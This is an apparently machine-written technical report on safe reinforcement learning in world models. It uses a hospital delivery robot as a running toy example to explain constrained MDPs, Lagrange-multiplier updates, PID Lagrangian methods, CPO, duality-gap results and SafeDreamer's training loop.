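# Lagrangian safety constraints in world-model rollouts, and how to specify the constraints correctly

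## What it means to constrain an agent that learns in imagination

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent gets better at a task by acting, observing the results and collecting a numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid harm while it does this. In some methods, the agent learns a model of its surroundings from past experience, practises on trajectories that the model generates, and keeps the predicted harm on those trajectories under a set limit. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this approach that later work often takes as its reference point.

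Learning in imagination is useful because trial and error on a real system is slow and expensive, and each trial can cause the harm that the limit should prevent, as Shmueli and Shperberg point out in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026). But safety then depends on the world model's predictions and on the written limit, and either can be wrong.

### A robot with a reward and a budget

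The running example in this report is a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to a ward through corridors it shares with patients. All its numbers are toy values. Every second, the robot receives an observation from its camera and distance sensors and chooses an action: steer, speed up, slow down or stop. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In practice, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After each action, the robot receives a reward, a number that scores progress on the task: 10 for a prompt delivery, 6 for a late one and 0 at every other moment. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

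Most methods discount this sum by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a prompt delivery 100 seconds away counts for about 3.7 points instead of 10. Discounting favours earlier rewards and keeps the sum finite when a run has no fixed end.

Nothing in this reward concerns patients. A robot that maximises it will brush past people whenever that saves time. So the designer adds a cost function, a rule for how much each situation or action counts against safety: here, 1 for every second in which the robot moves within a metre of a patient, and 0 otherwise. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem in which an agent maximises expected reward while one or more expected costs stay under set budgets. In symbols:

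$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. The cost budget $b$ is the largest total cost the agent may incur. Humans select this budget, according to *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents.

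The constraint holds on average, so single runs may exceed the budget $b$. If the cost is discounted as well as the reward, as in SafeDreamer's statement of the problem, $b$ is no longer a plain count of seconds, because a close pass two minutes into the trip counts only about 0.3 times as much as one at the start. Shmueli and Shperberg discount the reward but not the cost, which keeps the budget in seconds, a unit a ward manager could understand. We do the same for the toy robot, with a budget of 3 seconds of close passing per trip.

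### Why cost stays out of the reward

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty for close passes from the reward. Ray and colleagues give two reasons against this. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training does not guarantee safety during training. They add that safety engineers already think in terms of constraints, by naming hazards and keeping the system away from them.

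A fixed penalty can also fail for a mathematical reason, which the robot illustrates. Suppose it has two routes. The short one runs past the patients' day room, earns a reward of 10 for prompt delivery and involves 5 seconds of close passing. The long one uses a service corridor, earns only 6 because the delivery is late, and involves 1 second of close passing. With a penalty of $w$ per second, the short route scores $10 - 5w$ and the long one $6 - w$. If $w$ is below 1, the robot always takes the short route and exceeds its budget of 3 seconds. If $w$ is above 1, it always takes the long route and uses only a third of the budget. The best policy under the budget is to choose between the routes by tossing a fair coin, which averages 3 seconds of close passing and a reward of 8. No fixed penalty singles out this policy, because even at $w = 1$ both routes score 5, and so does any random mix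 of them.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) works through the general case. Even the ideal weight on cost relative to reward leaves other policies tied with the right one, and some of those can violate the constraint. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows a related result for a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. A reward that depends only on the current state and action, and stays the same over time, cannot express all the goals in this class. The usual solution is to adjust the weight on cost, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. Training raises the multiplier while cost exceeds the budget and lowers it while cost is below the budget.

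The coin toss satisfies the constraint even though half of the robot's trips reach 5 seconds, well over the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* acknowledges that engineers will struggle to defend a system that acts at random, because its decisions are harder to explain and accountability suffers. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, and checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

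The practical argument is probably the stronger of the two. Nurses and patients can understand and dispute a limit of "at most three seconds of close passing per trip", but not "a penalty of 1.0 per second", because the penalty's effect depends on everything else in the reward.

### What the agent learns to predict

A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of how such systems fail, defines it as a model that condenses the history of observations and actions into an internal state. Given that state and a candidate action, the model produces a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation, the reward, the safety cost and events such as the end of the run.

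For the robot, the internal state is a list of numbers that summarises the last stretch of corridor: where the walls are, who is walking where, and how fast the robot is going. The model trains on recorded trips. At each step it predicts the next internal state, then infers that state again using the actual observation, and training moves the prediction towards the inferred state. Once the predictions are good enough, the model can run without observations by feeding each predicted state back in as the start of the next step. The resulting trajectory is an imagined rollout. In SafeDreamer's training, these rollouts last 15 steps, which for the robot would be 15 seconds of imagined driving.

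An imagined rollout is useful for safety only if it includes costs. The cost head, a small network within the world model, predicts the cost of each predicted state. It learns from the costs in the recorded trips, just as a reward head learns from the recorded rewards, so it reproduces whatever costs were recorded. If the records assign a cost of 1 to each second close to a patient and 0 to each second close to a visitor, the head will learn to predict zero cost for being close to a visitor.

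The cost head also affects what the internal state retains. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that a safe choice depends on. For example, a patient standing half behind a linen trolley doesn't affect when the medicine arrives, so a model trained only on reward and images might well discard information about her. Training the model on cost as well makes it more likely to keep that information. Shmueli and Shperberg added a cost head to a world model that had none because, they argue, future cost would otherwise be estimated from a summary that wasn't trained to retain the relevant facts.

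Fifteen seconds is much shorter than a trip, and the danger may lie in the sixteenth. The cost critic covers the remainder. It is a network that estimates the total future cost from a given state, beyond the end of the imagined rollout. For a rollout of $H$ steps, the simplest combined estimate is

$$\hat{c}_0 + \gamma \hat{c}_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat{c}_{H-1} + \gamma^{H}\, V_C(s_H)$$

where the $\hat{c}$ terms come from the cost head and $V_C(s_H)$ is the critic's estimate at the last imagined state. If the robot's rollout contains one close second, right at the start, and the critic puts the remaining cost at 2, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 15$ the estimate is $1 + 0.86 \times 2$, or about 2.7. Well over half of that figure comes from a part of the trip that the world model never simulated. A reward critic does the same job for reward.

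The agent can use these estimates in two ways. It can run the world model on board and compare candidate action sequences when it makes each decision, or it can train a policy on imagined rollouts beforehand and then drive with the policy alone. SafeDreamer has versions of both. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on imagined rollouts may keep their biases even when it no longer uses the model.

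### Three conditions for a safe robot

Suppose that training ends and the robot's average cost in imagination is exactly 3 seconds per trip. Whether patients are safe depends on three conditions, and a failure of any one can undo the other two:

- The written constraint matches what people want. Close passing, measured at one metre and capped at three seconds, has to be a fair account of what patients and staff mean by a safe robot.
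- The world model predicts that constraint correctly. Wang and colleagues illustrate the failure with a hypothetical robot near a hidden obstacle: the internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, the planner picks it, and the robot cannot stop in time.
- The optimiser satisfies the constraint. Training has to find a policy whose predicted cost really is within the budget, and a badly tuned multiplier can miss it even when every prediction is right.

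A line of bookkeeping keeps these apart. Let $\hat{J}_C$ be the policy's cost in imagination and $J_C$ its cost in the real corridor, both by the written cost function. Let $J_W$ be the cost as the people on the ward would count it, and $b_W$ the budget they would accept. The amount by which the robot exceeds what people want is then

$$J_W - b_W = \underbrace{(J_W - J_C) + (b - b_W)}_{\text{specification error}} + \underbrace{(J_C - \hat{J}_C)}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{(\hat{J}_C - b)}_{\text{overshoot in training}}$$

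Specification error is the gap between the written cost function or budget and the safety that people wanted. Model error is the gap between what the world model predicts, including cost, and what happens. In the example, the robot's imagined cost is 3 seconds a trip and its budget is 3, so the overshoot is zero. On real trips it spends 4 seconds close to patients, so the model error is 1. The ward staff also count time close to visitors, which brings the total to 6, and they would have accepted only 2. The specification error is therefore $2 + 1 = 3$, because the cost function omits 2 seconds near visitors and the budget is 1 second too high. The robot met its target in training but exceeds what people wanted by 4 seconds a trip, and 3 of those seconds come from the specification, which was written before training began.

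The terms can also have opposite signs. A cost head that predicts too much cost may offset a cost function that assigns too little, so a good safety record does not show that each condition holds.

Model error is much easier to measure than specification error. It appears as soon as the robot drives, for example when the model predicted 3 and the log shows 4. Shmueli and Shperberg divide this error into errors about the cost of the present step and errors about where the agent goes next, and they run experiments to find out whether the model or the multiplier is responsible when an agent misses its limit. Specification error does not appear in the log, because the logged cost comes from the written function, which assigns zero to passing close to a visitor. Benchmarks tend to hide the problem altogether, because they define safety by the environment's cost function, so any agent that keeps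 this cost low counts as safe.

One weakness of this accounting is that it assumes a single $J_W$ and $b_W$ for the whole ward. A frail patient, a hurried nurse and the hospital's insurer may each have a different count and budget in mind, and then the specification error has no single value until someone decides whose to use.

### Parmar's objection

SafeDreamer and related methods address prediction and optimisation, but take the cost function and the budget as given. Parmar (2026) points out in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* that such methods therefore require correctly specified safety constraints, which are "themselves a specification and governance challenge". This suggests two different jobs. Someone has to write a cost function that counts the right things, and someone with the authority to do so has to decide what those things are.

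The remark is weak evidence. It is one sentence in a single-author preprint from April 2026, which Parmar describes as survey and analysis. The paper's experiments concern adversarial tampering with a world model's inputs and have no bearing on how people write constraints. Parmar supports the remark by citing a general paper on the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to act as its users intend. He does not reject the method, and elsewhere in the paper he recommends SafeDreamer-style planning as a protective measure.

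Ray and colleagues, who favour constrained reinforcement learning, addressed in 2019 the criticism that it only moves the alignment problem elsewhere, because a mistake in the cost function can still produce an unsafe agent. They replied that techniques for learning reward functions from human data can learn cost functions too, so their answer still depends on getting the cost function right. They also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would make the safety part easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building.

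Parmar's claim can still be tested. It is true but trivial if hand-written cost functions seldom fail in ways that matter. It is important if they fail often and the failures don't appear in the logs. It becomes a serious limit on the whole approach if human judgements, laws and technical standards cannot supply a better constraint that the people affected would accept.

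## Turning a cost budget into a training signal with a Lagrange multiplier

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms maximise a single number, so to use one on a CMDP, a designer has to express cost in the same units as reward. The Lagrange multiplier does this by setting how much reward to subtract for each unit of cost. The mathematics is the same for real trips and imagined rollouts, and only the source of the cost estimate changes.

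### From a constraint to a price

The Lagrangian combines the reward, the cost and the budget in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

$L$ subtracts $\lambda$ for each unit of cost over the budget and adds $\lambda$ for each unit under it. If $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda b$ is a constant, so maximising $L$ is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$ at each step, provided reward and cost use the same discount factor. Any standard algorithm can then train the policy.

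The constrained problem is equivalent to a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi, \lambda)$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, increasing $\lambda$ always lowers $L$, so the inner minimum is minus infinity. If the policy keeps within the budget, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$ (or at any $\lambda$, when the cost equals the budget exactly), and $L$ equals the reward. The outer maximisation therefore picks the highest-reward policy that satisfies the constraint. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) starts from this form to train an agent called LAMBDA on imagined rollouts.

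In this order the problem is useless for learning, because nearly every policy that exceeds the budget scores minus infinity and gives no hint of which way to improve. Algorithms reverse the order. They find the best policy for a given price, then look for the price at which that best value is lowest:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; d(\lambda), \qquad d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda)$$

This is the dual problem. Its value can never fall below the best reward achievable within the budget, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. In practice training alternates between two updates:

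$$\pi_k \approx \arg\max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - b)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Textbooks call this update dual ascent or dual descent, depending on the sign convention.

### Two routes and a price of 1.2

The hospital robot example needs slightly different numbers here, so that one route has zero cost. The fast route still earns 10 and involves 5 seconds of close passing. The slow route now runs through a basement that patients never enter, so its cost is 0, but it earns only 4 because the medicine arrives very late. The budget is an average of 2 seconds of close passing per trip.

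If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $5p$ and its expected reward is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$. The budget allows $p$ up to 0.4, so the best policy takes the fast route on 40% of trips and has an expected reward of 6.4.

The dual problem gives the same answer. At price $\lambda$ the fast route is worth $10 - 5\lambda$ and the slow route 4, so

$$d(\lambda) = \max(10 - 5\lambda,\; 4) + 2\lambda$$

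This equals $10 - 3\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is below 1.2 and $4 + 2\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is above 1.2. As $\lambda$ increases, it falls to a minimum of 6.4 at $\lambda = 1.2$, then rises.

The value 1.2 has a plain meaning. Loosening the budget from 2 seconds to 3 lets the robot take the fast route on 60% of trips and earn 7.6, which is 1.2 more. The multiplier is the reward gained per extra unit of budget, so a ward manager can read it as what the last second of caution costs in late deliveries. The price holds only over a range. Once the budget reaches 5 seconds the robot can always take the fast route, a looser budget gains nothing, and the multiplier drops to zero. The general rule is complementary slackness:

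$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_C(\pi^*) - b\big) = 0$$

At the solution, either the policy uses the whole budget or the price of cost is zero.

### Running the updates by hand

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.25, and the robot fully re-optimises its policy for each value of $\lambda$. Each round on the fast route exceeds the budget by 3 and raises $\lambda$ by 0.75. Each round on the slow route falls 2 below the budget and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.5.

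| Round | $\lambda$ | Fast route is worth | Slow route is worth | Robot takes | Cost | Next $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 | fast | 5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 4 | fast | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | slow | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 5 | 4 | fast | 5 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 4 | slow | 0 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 4 | slow | 0 | 0.75 |

Round 7 repeats round 2, so the updates cycle forever. In each cycle of five rounds the robot takes the fast route twice, so its average cost is exactly 2 and its average reward is 6.4. These averages are right even though no single round has the right policy. If the engineers stop training at round 4, they deploy a robot that passes close to patients for 5 seconds on every trip. A smaller step keeps the multiplier nearer to 1.2, but the robot still jumps between routes because one route is strictly better at every multiplier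 value except 1.2.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue that policies often tie at the correct multipliers, as they do in the case where a fixed penalty fails. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place. At the correct multipliers, every policy scores the same. They expect such ties wherever the best policy is random, because fixing the multipliers leaves an ordinary decision problem, which always has a deterministic policy among its best.

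Gradual learning adds a delay. A neural network takes many small steps towards the best policy for the current multiplier, and the multiplier keeps changing while it does so. In one run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier passed its critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy switched only at around 390,000. During this delay the multiplier rose further than it needed to, and the violation was larger.

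One remedy is to save every policy from training and pick one at random for deployment. Over the cycle in the table, this mixture has the right average cost. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this method takes a lot of memory and that its guarantee holds only on average over the random draw. A ward that draws one policy and keeps it has a 40% chance of getting a robot that always takes the fast route.

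Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose instead to keep updating the multiplier after deployment. Training produces a policy that takes the current multiplier as an extra input, and the deployed agent raises or lowers the multiplier according to the cost it has accumulated. The toy robot would then follow the cycle in the table from trip to trip and average 2 seconds in the long run, though individual trips would still reach 5 seconds. Nurses might find this pattern easier to accept than a coin toss.

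### What each kind of multiplier cures

A fixed penalty cannot oscillate, but someone has to guess its value, and it does not break the tie between routes. Dual ascent finds the multiplier automatically. The more elaborate rules below are meant to prevent the policy from swinging back and forth while the multiplier is adjusting.

The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared term. In the version that As and colleagues use, the policy maximises $J_R(\pi) - \Psi(\pi)$, where

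$$\Psi(\pi) = \begin{cases} \lambda_k\,(J_C - b) + \dfrac{\mu_k}{2}\,(J_C - b)^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu_k\,(J_C - b) \ge 0 \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu_k} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the multiplier follows $\lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\, \lambda_k + \mu_k(J_C - b))$. The coefficient $\mu_k$ never decreases during training. The second line of the formula is there because a square would otherwise start to penalise a policy for being too far below the budget.

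The squared term depends on the policy's average cost, so a mixture of routes can score higher than either route alone. With $\mu = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the toy robot does best by taking the fast route on 64% of trips, at an average cost of 3.2. This exceeds the budget by 1.2, which raises the multiplier to 1.2, and the next policy takes the fast route on exactly 40% of trips. The toy problem converges in two rounds because reward rises linearly with cost and the robot solves each round perfectly. Real problems take longer, but the same mechanism still helps because the policy update now penalizes each unit of cost by $\lambda_k + \mu_k(J_C - b)$, which responds immediately when cost exceeds the budget.

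Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, get a similar response by changing only the multiplier. They observe that dual ascent adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. While cost exceeds the budget the multiplier keeps rising, so it peaks at the very moment when cost has come back down to the limit. The high price then pushes cost far below the budget, the multiplier drains away, and cost climbs again. Their rule adds two terms to the accumulated one:

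$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - b$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero, and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, which give PID its name. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule reduces to dual ascent.

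Suppose the robot's cost rises from 1 to 1.8 under a budget of 2, and the running sum falls from 5 to 4.8. With $K_I = 0.1$, the integral term alone lowers the multiplier from 0.50 to 0.48, although the robot is heading for a violation. Adding $K_P = 0.5$ and $K_D = 1$ makes the multiplier $-0.10 + 0.48 + 0.80 = 1.18$, which penalizes cost more strongly before the robot exceeds the budget.

Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots seek goals among hazards. Dual ascent oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. Raising its step size removed the oscillation, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In the four environments they studied in detail, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training over a wide range of step sizes. The right multiplier also depends on the scale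 of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 raises the right multiplier in the toy example to 12, and an update rule with constants tuned for 1.2 then responds too weakly. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, which made the learning curves nearly identical across reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

Other groups' results are mixed. In a small experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the PID rule barely oscillated, while a plain primal-dual method, which updates the policy and multiplier simultaneously, ended on a policy that violated the constraint. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID rule and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but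 a worse 99th percentile (83 against 64). The PID rule usefully smooths the learning curves in several tests, but this doesn't mean the final policy will be safer.

Nor can it stop the cycle in the table, where the robot re-optimises fully in each round and there is no delay to correct. Lu and colleagues attack that cycle with entropy regularisation, a small bonus for acting randomly. With a bonus weight of 1, the toy robot takes the fast route with probability

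$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 5\lambda)}}$$

so its behaviour changes smoothly with the price instead of jumping at 1.2. The same updates with the same step size now give prices of 0, 0.75, 1.38, 1.24, 1.30 and 1.27, and they settle near 1.28, where the robot takes the fast route on 40% of trips. The last policy is finally the right one. In larger problems the bonus distorts the result a little, and a designer who wants a smaller error has to accept slower training. For their fastest method with one policy step per multiplier step, Lu and colleagues prove that the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in both reward and constraint. Halving the error therefore multiplies the work by about 11. Their proofs cover problems with a finite table of states and a simple class of policies built on fixed features, and their main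 experiments have 21 and 25 states, so they are a long way from a robot with a camera.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do without a price that drifts from one update to the next. Their method, CPO, solves a small constrained problem at each update and restricts how far the policy may move. It relies on the advantage of an action, which measures how much more reward (or cost) the action brings than the current policy's average in the same state. From policy $\pi_k$, the update is

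$$\begin{aligned} \pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \\ \text{subject to}\;\;& J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le b, \\ & \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta \end{aligned}$$

The averages are over states the old policy visits and actions the new one would choose. The last line defines the trust region. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. As long as this difference stays within a small limit $\delta$, the old policy's data still predict the new policy's cost fairly well.

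CPO aims to keep every policy during training close to the budget, whereas a multiplier may take many violating updates to reach the right price. Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case limit:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This is much weaker than it looks. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the excess term is 140, against a budget of 2. A version with strict guarantees exists, but it takes steps too small to be practical when $\gamma$ is near 1, so CPO gives up strictness for speed. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly describes CPO as bounding the worst-case violation at each step, which is a different thing from preventing it.

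Stooke and colleagues note that CPO also needs a time-consuming search at every update, and that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in the Safety Gym comparison by Ray and colleagues. That comparison is probably the main reason to start with a multiplier.

### What zero duality gap guarantees

All the multiplier methods solve the dual problem and hope that its answer is also the answer to the constrained problem. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the two optimal values are equal under three conditions:

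- The reward and cost at each step are bounded.
- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The policy may be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state.

The result is surprising because the problem isn't convex in the policy, and non-convex problems usually have a duality gap. The proof represents a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies there is a third whose visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, and its reward and cost are the same weighted average. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. In the toy example that function is the straight line $4 + 1.2b$ up to a budget of 5. If the hospital forbade random choices, the best policy within the budget would be the slow route, with a reward of 4, while the dual value would stay at 6.4, leaving a gap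 of 2.4.

Setting the budget to $b = 0$, to require that a cost never occur, violates Slater's condition. The robot can meet this budget but can't get strictly below it, because cost is never negative. Dual ascent can therefore raise the multiplier but never lower it, so any spurious prediction of cost raises it permanently.

Neural networks meet the third condition only approximately. Paternain and colleagues bound the gap for a network that can match the action probabilities of any policy to within $\epsilon$:

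$$\text{gap} \le \big(B_R + \lambda_\epsilon\, B_C\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest reward and cost in one step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With $B_R = 10$, $B_C = 1$, $\lambda_\epsilon = 1.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.01, the bound is 11.2, which is more than the robot's total reward of 6.4. The actual gap may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Paternain and colleagues add that most networks in use cannot match arbitrary policies, because they output only the mean and perhaps the spread of a distribution. A robot whose network outputs a mean steering angle cannot represent "left 40% of the time, right 60%" at a junction, because a single bell curve covering both corridors is centred on the wall between them.

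The convergence proof also assumes that the learner comes within a fixed distance of the best policy for every value of the multiplier. Paternain and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with two bridges, one of them unsafe. The gap vanished when they computed the best path exactly for each multiplier value. It shrank more slowly when they took a single learning step per value, and in that case their theory guarantees only that the gap comes within some error of zero.

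Equal values don't guarantee that the last policy is a good one, as the cycling robot shows. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues also concerns only one known environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, a 2025 paper, gives an example where the duality gap is above zero because the constraint has to hold for the worst of a range of transition models. The gap is zero when the range contains a single model. This matters for world models because a natural defence against their errors is to train several and use the most pessimistic prediction. LAMBDA takes the highest cost estimate among its sampled models, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

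The theorem also doesn't cover violations during training. Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual convergence proofs need the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so training can produce many violating policies before the multiplier takes full effect. Those violations harm no one in imagined rollouts. But the world model needs fresh data, so from time to time the robot has to run its current policy in the real corridor, and in round 4 of the table that policy takes the fast route every time.

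## Training and planning inside the world model: SafeDreamer step by step

SafeDreamer alternates between training on imagined rollouts and running episodes in an environment to collect new data. In all of Huang and colleagues' experiments, that environment is a simulator, so "real cost" in this section means the cost the simulator returns, not the cost the world model predicts.

SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested on more than 150 tasks with the same settings in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). DreamerV3 predicts rewards but does not model cost separately. SafeDreamer adds a cost head, a cost critic and a choice of three methods for using them.

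### One training cycle

The agent first acts at random to fill a store of recorded experience. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 recorded sequences of 16 steps from the store, with their observations, actions, rewards and costs, and update the world model on them.
2. Convert the recorded observations into internal states, and start a 15-step imagined rollout from each one. With 1,024 starting states, this makes about 15,000 imagined steps.
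3. Update the reward critic and the cost critic on these rollouts.
4. Update the actor, which is the network that holds the policy, and the Lagrange multiplier if the variant has one.
5. Run an episode in the environment, add it to the store and record its total cost.

Acting at random is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital would have to fill the store another way, for example with trips a nurse drove by remote control.

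### The world model and its loss

The internal state has two parts. A recurrent memory $h_t$ carries information forward from earlier steps, and a code $z_t$ describes the present moment with 48 variables that each take one of 48 values. At each step

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

where $a$ is the action and $o$ the observation. The encoder $q$ infers the code from the memory and the current observation, while the predictor $p$ guesses the same code from the memory alone. In an imagined rollout, the guess $\hat{z}_t$ replaces $z_t$. If a patient has just stepped behind a linen trolley, the robot's current image no longer shows her, and what the model knows about her has to survive in $h_t$.

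The memory and the code together form the state $s_t$, from which the model predicts everything else. With SafeDreamer's settings filled in, the training loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \sum_{t}\Big[\,& 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big[z_t \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(\hat{z}_t)\big] + 0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{sg}(z_t) \,\|\, \hat{z}_t\big] \\ & - \ln O(o_t \mid s_t) - \ln R(r_t \mid s_t) - \ln C(c_t \mid s_t)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

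The KL terms compare the encoder's probabilities for the code with the predictor's. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed. The term with weight 0.5 therefore trains the predictor to anticipate the encoder's code, and the term with weight 0.1 trains the encoder to choose codes that are easy to anticipate. The encoder's weight is small because a code that never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless. Hafner and colleagues also guard against such a code by switching off both KL terms once they are small enough.

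The other three terms train the model to reproduce the observation, the reward and the cost. SafeDreamer adds the cost term, which is large when the cost head assigned a low probability to the cost recorded in the log. For example, when a close pass happens, the term adds 2.3 to the loss if the head assigned it a 10% probability, and 0.1 if the head assigned it 90%.

All three terms have weight 1, but an image consists of thousands of numbers, while the cost is a single number that is usually zero. A world model can therefore reach a low total loss and still predict rare costs badly. Huang and colleagues suspect that this rarity slows learning. They report that weighting unsafe steps more heavily in the cost term can reduce costs faster, though the best weight depends on the task.

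### Estimating cost beyond the fifteenth step

Instead of consulting the critic once, at the last imagined state, SafeDreamer consults it at every step and blends the answers, a technique called TD($\lambda$):

$$C^{\lambda}(s_t) = \hat{C}(s_t) + \gamma\Big[(1-\lambda)\,V_C(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\, C^{\lambda}(s_{t+1})\Big], \qquad C^{\lambda}(s_H) = V_C(s_H)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the cost head, $V_C$ is the cost critic, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997. The blending weight $\lambda$ is 0.95 and is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier, which this section writes as $\lambda_p$. Blending is a compromise between estimates that use the critic after a few predicted steps, which depend heavily on the critic's errors, and estimates that use it later, which depend on many random predicted steps.

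For example, a rollout might have three states, with $\gamma$ set to 1 for simplicity. The cost head predicts a cost of 0 at the first state and 1 at the second. The critic estimates the total future cost as 2.5 from the second state and 0.5 from the third. Working backwards, we get an estimate of 0.5 at the third state, $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ at the second, and $0.05 \times 2.5 + 0.95 \times 1.5 = 1.55$ at the first. The critic's 2.5 has a weight of only 0.05, so the result stays close to the rollout's estimate of 1.5. In a full 15-state rollout, the estimate that uses the cost head for as long as possible gets about half of the total weight. The reward estimate uses the same formula with the reward head and the reward critic.

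These estimates are the targets that the critics learn to predict. Costs are sparse and uneven, which makes them hard to learn directly, so each critic outputs probabilities over a row of bins on a compressed scale:

$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1)$$

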